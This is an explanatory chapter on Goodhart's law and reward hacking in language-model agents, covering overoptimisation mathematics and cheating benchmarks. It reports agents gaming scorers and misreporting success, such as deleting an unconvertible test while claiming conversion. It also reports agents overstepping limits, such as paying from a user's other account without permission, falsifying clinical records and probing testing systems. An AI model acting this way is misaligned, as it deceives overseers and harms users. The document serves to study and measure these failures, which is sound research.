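In adversarial Goodhart, someone, or the agent itself, games the measurement. For example, an agent with permission to edit tickets could move the ones it cannot solve between queues until the balance term reaches its maximum.

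One behaviour can belong to more than one variant. Empty closure is extremal if it arises by chance during training, and adversarial if the agent works out how the designer calculates the score and acts on that knowledge.

### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let V be the true value of a run and Z an error that has nothing to do with V. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is

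P = V + Z

The variances of V and Z add up to 2, so P has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best of 100 runs has an expected proxy of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. V and Z have equal variance, so each contributes half of that on average, which makes the expected true value about 1.77.

The general rule for normal errors appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at 0, the expected true value of a run with proxy p is

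p · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

If the error's standard deviation doubles, its variance becomes 4 and V's share of the proxy's variance falls from a half to a fifth. The best of 100 by proxy then has a higher expected proxy, 5.61, but a lower expected true value, 1.12.

*Embedded Agency* describes this as the variant that seems easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. A designer who knows the two variances can halve every score and get an unbiased forecast. However, this doesn't improve the choice of run, because the same run still scores highest.

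It is also possible to calculate how far best-of-n sampling moves the agent from its base policy. Take a run whose proxy beats a share u of all runs. Best-of-n returns it n·u^(n−1) times as often as the base policy does. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected runs gives the KL divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The formula is exact when no two outputs tie and an upper limit when some do. It doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, so selecting on pure noise moves the policy as far as selecting on a perfect score.

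### Rare and very large errors

When errors are normally distributed, more selection always helps, though by less than the increase in the proxy score. That can change if a few errors are enormous. Suppose a logging fault, unrelated to how good a run was, adds between 100 and 1,000,000 points to the score of one run in 1,000.

| Samples n | KL in nats | Expected proxy, normal error | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value with the fault |
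|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | about 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | about 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 | about 0 |

With 10,000 samples, at least one run has almost certainly hit the fault. The run with the largest fault gets the highest score, but its true value is that of a run chosen at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that optimising a score can fail when its error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. If the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, a very high score almost always comes from one extreme error on an otherwise ordinary output. The expected true value therefore returns to the base policy's average as the score required for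 selection rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, the score and the true value are negatively correlated among the top scores.

A KL penalty can also fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A policy that produces an error above 10,000 in one run out of 1,000 adds more than 10 to its average score, but diverges from the original policy by only about 0.01 nats. Producing an error above 1,000,000 in one run out of 100,000 also adds more than 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 nats in either case.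 With heavy tails, a policy can therefore have a huge expected score and almost no divergence, yet no more true value than the original.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, which are language models trained to predict people's preferences. The scores of 16,000 ordinary outputs were roughly normally distributed. A search for unusual strings with high scores found only small gains, and the strings were very improbable. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Both models were small, and errors in practice are rarely independent of quality, but the tests suggest that heavy tails do not explain most reward hacking of models like these.

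Bounding a score keeps any single error from outweighing everything else. The support desk's score, for example, can never exceed 0.70, but empty closure still earns 0.66. An unlimited term, such as successes divided by cost, lacks even this protection, because the score can grow without limit as cost approaches zero.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how real reward models fail as optimisation against them increases. They needed a true objective that they could compute many thousands of times. Human judgement was too expensive for that, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of a GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n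 sampling or reinforcement learning.

As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

- best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α sets how fast it rises early on, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. The constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and return to zero at 25 nats, or around 200 billion samples. In practice, the number of samples needed can keep a developer from reaching the worst part of the curve.

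Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then fit new results with up to 60,000. They attribute the gap between the proxy and gold scores, while the gold score is still rising, to the regressional variant. Independent normal errors never make the gold score fall, so its later fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

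With larger proxy models, the gold score peaked higher and declined less. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model had less to gain from optimisation but did not overoptimise more, as its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the optimisation pressure of different methods.

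These experiments are dated, and their design has limits. A model produced the gold score, so the curves don't measure any difference between that model's scores and what people want. The proxy and gold models had the same architecture and may have shared errors. The researchers also considered their language models too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

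*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement-learning formula still fit, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, so overoptimisation doesn't require an explicit score. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

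The relation between pressure and data took longer to pin down. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy within K of the base policy can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data impose a separate limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. Even perfect use of the data can do no better than pick the best of those answers, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. K should therefore grow in step with log M. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's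 mistakes.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. These peaks followed √(log M) closely and clearly did not grow in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. More preference data therefore extends the safe range, but each further extension requires a much larger increase in data.

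### The point past which selection does harm

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the top of such a curve the hacking threshold. Past this setting, more selection lowers the expected true reward while the proxy and the divergence keep rising. The paper compares this effect to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

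A small example from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the threshold easy to calculate. A model has only five possible outputs, and two flawed proxies score them:

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
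| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Without selection, the expected true value is 0.31. Best-of-n at first returns the excellent output c more often, and the expected true value peaks at 0.68 with eight samples. Larger samples contain d and e more often. With 100 samples, the expected proxy score is 0.95, but the expected true value is 0.29, which is lower than without selection. With 4,096 samples, best-of-n almost always returns e, whose true value is 0.10.

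Proxy B makes its worst mistake on the most common output, a, and no amount of selection is safe. Even choosing whichever of two samples scores higher on the proxy lowers the expected true value from 0.31 to 0.18.

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns for the true reward as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise. Their theorem that any bounded, non-negative true reward changes direction at most once under best-of-n and similar methods is too strong. Suppose the 90% of outputs with the lowest proxy scores have a true reward of 0, the next 9% have 1, the next 0.99% have 0, and the top 0.01% have 1. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is then 0.09 with one sample, 0.70 with 20, 0.10 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 100,000, so it changes direction twice. There is a single peak if the true reward rises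 and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, which is plausible for many proxies, but a designer would have to check it.

HedgeTune, the algorithm for finding the threshold, needs a sample of outputs with both true rewards and proxy scores, because proxy scores alone don't show where the true reward peaks.

### Training, selection and prompts

The same flawed score can act through a model's parameters, through a choice among its outputs or through its prompt. Wahi compares the three routes, using an account of reward hacking that Wang and colleagues call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It involves three forces:

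- Compression is the loss of information that comes with any proxy.
- Amplification is the effect of search. A mistake that the base policy exposes once in a thousand outputs can become the usual result.
- Co-adaptation occurs when the agent and its evaluator change in response to each other. Developers repair the score, the agent adapts to the repair, and the two may settle on a shared blind spot.

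Compression happens before any optimisation starts, so all three routes inherit it. They differ in how they amplify an error and in what remains afterwards:

| | Training | Selection | Prompt revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which output reaches the user | The instructions, examples or notes the model reads |
| What carries over to later tasks | The new model | Nothing, unless someone also tunes the scorer or its settings | The revised text |
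| What limits the change | Data, computing and any penalty on divergence | The number of samples, which caps the divergence | Length and number of edits, which do not cap the divergence |
| What a reviewer can inspect | Parameters that are hard to interpret | The candidates and their scores | Readable text with effects that are hard to predict |

Ranking the routes by how far they can move behaviour fails because the direction of the move matters more than its size. Wahi shows this with another small example, in which three outputs are equally likely and all worth 0, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is a large move, with a divergence of 0.28 nats, and it reduces the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is a move of only 0.013 nats, but it raises the overestimate to 0.40.

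Divergence does give an upper limit. If the proxy's error always lies in an interval of width W, the average overestimate can change by at most

W·√(KL/2)

This limit is useful for small moves, since at 0.02 nats the average changes by at most a tenth of W. But the average can never change by more than W anyway, so the formula adds nothing beyond 2 nats, which best-of-n passes at 20 samples. Applying the limit to prompts requires measuring how much the outputs change. Counting edited words doesn't measure this, because one added line can change an agent's behaviour far more than a long addition does.

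Wahi also applies the three routes to the model with five outputs. Wahi models training as a formula that can shift probability freely among the outputs, with a penalty on divergence, and the prompt as a cruder control that can only push along one fixed feature, up to a limit. The table gives the expected true value at each method's strongest setting. The starting value is 0.31.

| Route | Proxy A, which overrates rare outputs | Proxy B, which overrates a common one |
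|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.40, after a peak of 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10, after a peak of 0.68 | 0 |
| Prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The prompt does best with proxy A because it is too imprecise to concentrate on the rare output e. With proxy B it does nearly as badly as selection, because it only has to produce more of what the model already does. These figures depend on the settings, and the formulas are much simpler than real training or prompting, but they still show that no route is safest for every error.

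Optimising a prompt can also raise a score without serving its purpose. Wahi reports a production system in which the revised prompt made a model fill its explanations with keywords that the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision at identifying defects did not change. People can read a prompt, so they are more likely to spot such a trick there than in a model's parameters. But a revised prompt applies the trick to every later case, whereas selecting one output that happens to score well affects only that output.

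Co-adaptation can help as well as harm. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning. Splitting the same total distance d into k equal stages raises the predicted gold score by β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which is doubtful if each new evaluator misses the same errors as the last. The formula also predicts that retraining does not reduce the regressional part of the loss.

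### Reward hacking within a context

Feedback on its earlier attempts is enough for an agent to exploit a score during a single task, without training or anyone rewriting its prompt. Alexander Pan and colleagues named this in-context reward hacking in 2024. By their definition, it occurs when both the proxy and some harmful side effect are higher at the end of a run than at the start. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes the experiments.

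In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts about 100 news stories. In each round, it tried to write a more engaging post than the last. Another model judged which was more engaging, and the winner became the starting point for the next round. Over about ten rounds, both engagement scores and measured toxicity rose. The first post about a deadly crowd crush in South Korea reported the deaths and called for prayers. By round 11, the post blamed faulty leadership and warned readers that their own city could be next. No one had asked for an angrier tone, but the more engaging posts tended to use harsher language. A second toxicity classifier gave similar results. No real readers took part, so the engagement scores were only a model's estimates.

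Pan calls this output refinement, because the agent improves a piece of work. In policy refinement, the agent changes its plan after hitting an obstacle. One agent, asked to pay a bill, found too little money in the account. It tried to add funds, failed, looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of those without permission. The error message showed only that the first plan was impossible, and the agent used its general knowledge to come up with another.

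In a test with 144 simulated tasks, some tool calls failed by design. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completed more tasks by working around the failures, but their violations tended to become more severe after each failure. Later steps in a task are often the ones that move money or delete files, which may explain part of this increase.

Neither instructions nor larger models solved the problem. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic posts reduced the increase in toxicity but did not stop it. Larger models in the Claude 3 family produced more engaging posts than smaller ones, but also more toxic ones. All these models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. However, the mechanism requires only a score, a memory of earlier attempts and enough skill to improve on them, and a single-round test would miss it.

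*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a countermeasure that also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Before the task starts, the model lists safety constraints that the user may have forgotten, such as leaving protected files alone. At each step, it generates several candidate outputs or actions, combines good ones, rewrites bad ones, and has another model choose the candidate that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the agent stops.

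They repeated both kinds of experiment. The toxicity growth rate is the share of runs in which toxicity tended to rise from round to round. The occurrence rate is the share of tool-using tasks in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, found reward hacking.

| Model | Toxicity growth rate without and with LCO | Occurrence rate without and with LCO | Helpfulness without and with LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% → 46.2% | 31.7% → 7.0% | 6.24 → 6.24 |
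| GPT-4 | 76.0% → 36.7% | 22.2% → 7.0% | 7.57 → 7.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.8% → 42.9% | 21.5% → 4.2% | 6.69 → 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% → 52.6% | 33.1% → 6.3% | 6.22 → 6.36 |

If toxicity only fluctuated at random, it would tend to rise in about half the runs. By that standard, LCO removed the upward trend in all four models, and in GPT-4 toxicity tended to fall. However, the rate measures how often toxicity rises, so a slight rise counts the same as a steep one.

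A much simpler method, instructing the model to put safety before the task, gave lower toxicity growth rates than LCO on GPT-3.5 (42.1%) and Qwen2.5 (35.0%). On GPT-3.5 it also matched LCO's occurrence rate and had a higher helpfulness score (8.41). It worked far less well on GPT-4, where toxicity still tended to rise in 70.0% of runs. LCO's results also vary within the study. Its occurrence rate is 7.0% on both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the main results, but 0.7% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on GPT-3.5 in a separate comparison of its components.

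With five candidates per step, LCO's extra safety took 6,830 tokens and 34.5 model calls per task, compared with 1,030 tokens and 4.6 calls for the unprotected agent. Three candidates gave almost the same occurrence rate with about 4,890 tokens. A simple penalty on tokens or calls would count all of this extra safety work against the agent.

Wan and colleagues also used the same toxicity classifier to guide the search among candidate posts and to measure the result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from posts that get better scores from the classifier without being any kinder. Measuring the result with a classifier that wasn't used in the search would be a better test.

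## Reward hacking by language model agents

Wan and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify runs as reward hacking. Every published rate of reward hacking depends on a similar classification, because a high score doesn't show how the agent earned it, and an agent can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the score.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy through behaviour that fails the true objective. The high score must result from the mismatch between the proxy and the objective, as when a support desk agent scores well by closing tickets without resolving them.

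The definition leaves out what the agent intended. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, likewise counts an action as cheating whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. The action must reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit, and must either fall outside the scope of the task or break an explicit rule.

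Several other kinds of behaviour are easy to confuse with reward hacking:

| Behaviour | Score | True objective | Example on the support desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | Failed | The agent closes tickets unread |
| Reward tampering | High | Usually failed | The agent edits the file from which the program calculates its score |
| Honest error | High or low | Failed | The agent misreads an invoice and refunds the wrong amount |
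| Goal misgeneralisation | High in training | Served in training, failed later | Every customer who asked for a refund in training was owed one, so the agent learns to refund anyone who asks |
| Legitimate surprise | High or low | Served | The agent repairs the billing fault behind half the tickets |

Reward tampering is a special case of reward hacking. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as manipulation of the channel that delivers the reward. An agent that can set its own score no longer needs to do any of the task. Anthropic's *Reward tampering* examines whether milder behaviour, which satisfies the letter of a model's training but not its spirit, could in principle develop into reward tampering.

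In goal misgeneralisation, the agent pursues an unintended objective even though the feedback in training was correct. For example, an agent may learn to refund everybody if every customer in its training cases was owed a refund. Changing the score would not help, because the score was correct for every case it covered. The designer would have to add training cases in which some customers ask for refunds they are not owed.

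Honest error is the hardest behaviour to distinguish from reward hacking. One test is to change what the score rewards and train the agent again. If an agent closes tickets unread because it is rewarded for closing them, it should stop when the designer rewards solved problems instead, but it will probably continue if the cause is that it cannot read the attachments. Few researchers can repeat a training run for every suspicious case, so they usually judge from the record of what the agent did.

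### Shortcuts that nobody forbade

The results of CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, depend heavily on how cheating is defined. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes ten categories of task in areas such as mathematics, programming and professional work. Each task contains bait that can lead the agent to a ready-made answer, and no instruction forbids using it. In the September 2026 results, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6.

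Looking for an existing solution is arguably good practice in most jobs, so whether it counts as reward hacking depends on the purpose of the task. A copied design is worthless if the purpose is to find out whether the agent can design a protein, but copying a working protein is fine if someone simply needs one that works.

In one run, a Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of designs by another agent. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them because that would be wrong, and then opened the file. It had been given no rule against this, so it had evidently inferred the purpose of the task, and ignorance is unlikely to explain why it opened the file.

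The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test using information beyond what the designers intended and what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. Applying this criterion does not require knowing what the agent was thinking. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug could not normally look up the fix, because nobody would have written it yet. By this standard, finding the fix online during a test is cheating even if the agent broke no rule.

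In the opposite case, a rule exists but the agent seems to think it allows the action. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described the action as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted, which AISI says may reflect genuine misunderstanding. The score is misleading whether the agent misunderstands the rule or knowingly ignores it, but the first problem calls for clearer wording and the second for different training.

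*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tested models in four scenarios with prompts ranging from "Please win at all costs" to "Please don't cheat", and found their behaviour highly sensitive to the wording. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*).

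Instructions alone are not enough to prevent reward hacking, though. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports on 100 agents that Google DeepMind set to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, with instructions not to cheat. One found a weakness in the program that graded the proofs, the trick spread through the group in 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter reported the cheating, a larger share than took part in it, which suggests that the instruction was clear enough to many of the agents and that agents running side by side can differ greatly in how they act on it.

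A prompt can also warn only against the exploits its author has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known weaknesses in coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. This makes it possible to test whether a general warning also works against exploits that the prompt does not describe.

### Grid worlds with a hidden score

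Artificial tasks can include a measurement of the true objective, which real tasks seldom have. The AI Safety Gridworlds are small maps that researchers designed in 2017 for simple learning agents, and in June 2026 Çağatan and Zhao adapted them for language models. In five of the nine environments, the agent receives an observed reward while a hidden reward measures how well it serves the designers' purpose. The prompts contained only the map, the agent's identity and the available actions, with no mention of a goal or of safety.

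Four of the environments work like this:

- **Absent Supervisor:** A short route crosses a square that costs the agent points, but only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward deducts the points either way.
- **Tomato Watering:** The agent can water tomatoes, or use a bucket that makes all of them look watered.
- **Boat Race:** The agent earns points by crossing arrows in the right direction. The purpose is to complete laps.
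- **Safe Interruptibility:** A square on the route may shut the agent down, and the agent should not try to prevent this.

The table gives average rewards for two of the four models tested:

| Environment | GPT-5 mini, observed | GPT-5 mini, hidden | Qwen3 Thinking, observed | Qwen3 Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
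| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reward hacking appears without any training on these tasks. The tomato results are a good example, since the models collected far more reward than their watering deserved. The results from the other environments are less clear. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not taking advantage of being unwatched, and they may not have known that anybody objects to the route. The two rewards still differ when the supervisor is away, because only the hidden reward then includes the penalty.

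In Boat Race, GPT-5 mini often stepped back and forth over a single arrow. This was a poor strategy even for earning the visible reward, although it resembles a typical exploit. Qwen3 Thinking completed laps and earned more of both the visible and the hidden reward.

The high hidden reward for Qwen3 Thinking in Safe Interruptibility is misleading in the other direction, because the model achieved its perfect safety record by mistake. It took the shutdown square for an object to collect and walked straight into it. Once shut down, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. The reward is therefore not evidence that the model accepts being shut down.

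To test the effect of optimisation, Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward in four environments. Before training, the models did poorly on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no comparable gap between them. In Boat Race, the trained models learned a much more efficient version of the back-and-forth loop. The two larger models reached an observed reward of about 22, nearly as much as Qwen3 Thinking had earned with real laps, so the observed reward could not distinguish the loop from the race. Their hidden reward ended near 0.

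In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The gap between the two widened during training, but the hidden reward also rose substantially, so training on the flawed score still made this model better at the real task. In the two smallest models, the hidden reward stayed near zero.

The researchers tried several remedies in Absent Supervisor. They gave credit for single steps as well as whole runs, showed the models more of their own history, prompted them to explore, and rewarded varied output. Prompting the models to explore delayed their use of the unsafe route but did not prevent it, because they were competent enough to find a rewarding route at once and hardly ever tried the safe one, and training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in some attempts.

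A penalty for each step can train an agent to fail quickly. In Island Navigation, the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, and stepping into the water ends the run. Smaller models mistook the water for the goal. Training reinforced the mistake because a run that ended quickly in the water lost fewer points than a long, aimless walk, and the models never learned that a much better outcome was available. The observed and hidden rewards are identical in this environment, so a gap between proxy and purpose cannot explain the result.

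### How often current agents cheat

Grid worlds isolate the mechanism, but they are very different from the work people give to agents. Earlier tests of coding agents had found cheating in more realistic tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), models wrote the expected answers to the test cases directly into a program that was supposed to calculate them.

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, they cover 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching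 a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Across 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. For the four models with openly available parameters, it was between 16.6% and 44.1%.

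Other tests give quite different figures:

| Test | Situation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Ordinary tasks with a chance to cheat | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| CheatBench, September 2026 | Planted shortcuts that no instruction forbids | 48.2% | 81.5% |
| CheatBench, later figures in IT Brew | The same benchmark with newer models | 11% | 78% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking exercises with explicit limits | 7.8% | 14.1% |

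The AISI range comes from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Opus 5.5 appears in both of the more recent tests. Its rate was 11% on CheatBench, the lowest in that test, and 4.1% in Gray Swan's. Each figure measures how often the model did what one group of researchers counts as cheating, in situations that group designed, so neither is the model's true tendency to cheat.

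An average can also hide where the cheating happens. An agent that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest has a cheating rate of 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would have good reason to prefer the second agent. On CheatBench, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of the knowledge-work scenarios, such as writing reports.

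Small differences between models may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank near the top is uncertain. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be explained by this kind of uncertainty.

A low rate of cheating is less reassuring when an agent has many chances to cheat. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that agents "meet chances like these many times a day in ordinary work". If an agent has an independent 0.8% probability of cheating at each chance, the probability that it cheats at least once in 100 chances is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Best-of-n sampling makes cheating even more common if cheating raises the score.

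Researchers design these tests to contain temptations, however, and much ordinary work may contain fewer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) searched 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them, and severe cases of evading oversight in a similar share. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. Agents therefore also behave this way in work that nobody designed to tempt them. The rates are per session and cover only severe cases, so they do not show that the researchers' tests exaggerate the problem.

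Every figure for how often agents cheat also depends on how much of the cheating is detected. AISI used a language model to read the records of runs and calls its results lower bounds. The agents' written reasoning was of limited help because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Asking the agents afterwards whether they had cheated was also unreliable.

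AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and suggests that training methods matter more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools, where an agent might skip a required check or infer the answer from information near the task. Models with more reinforcement learning after their initial training tended to cheat more often. The low rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest this tendency is avoidable, since both companies use a lot of this training for agents. But a developer that knows what cheating tests look for can also train against those patterns, which is a reason to value private scenarios. Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

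### Agents with a number to reach

Most of these agents had a task and a hidden check, but developers who steer an agent with a composite score often give it an explicit number to raise. In the clinical-trial scenario of Li, Fung and colleagues, the target was 50 patients a day when only 30 qualified, and one model falsified records to reach it.

A calculation with invented values shows why the form of the target matters. Suppose that inviting all 50 patients is worth 1 point. An agent that falsifies records can always reach 50, but it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 3 points. The expected penalty for falsifying is therefore 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points.

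| Form of the target | Honest result (30 patients) | Falsified result (50 patients) | Gain from falsifying | Worth it at a cost of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Credit for each patient | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | No |

Under an all-or-nothing target, honest work scores nothing once the target is out of reach, so only a violation can raise the score. Partial credit reduces the incentive to falsify but does not remove it. If the chance of being caught were 10%, falsifying would have a higher expected score than honest work under both scoring rules. If the score had no penalty for violations, as in the support desk's formula, even a small gain would be enough to favour falsifying.

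Language models that read a target in a prompt do not necessarily reason like this, and one model in that study never deliberately broke its rules. But if a developer trained an agent on the all-or-nothing score, only the falsified runs would score above average, and training would make such runs more likely even if the agent never reasoned about the score.

One of AISI's hacking exercises had no solution because of a faulty set-up. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. An agent that could get credit for reporting that the task was impossible would have had a better option.

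### A legal model that stopped answering

Targets at least concern the result. Scores built from surface features reward the appearance of good work, and Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on one to see what would happen. They gave Qwen3-8B yes-or-no questions about law and rewarded each response y by

r(y) = 1.0·c + 0.7·l + 0.3·w

where c is the number of citations, l the number of legal terms and w the length in words. The program measures each feature in standard deviations from its average before training and caps it at 3 in either direction. No part of the reward depends on the answer.

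The reward rose steadily during training, from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 new questions, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
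| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped giving answers, though it had not obviously become worse at law. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence of improvement. On a smaller set of questions, the share of answers that were right fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one out of five.

Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never answering is the best response to any such score that does not penalise it. The proof is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that a response can contain as many citations, legal terms and words with an answer as without one. A long essay that ends with "Yes" would then score as well as one that gives no answer, so the model has no reason to leave the answer out. A long essay without an answer scores higher only than short responses.

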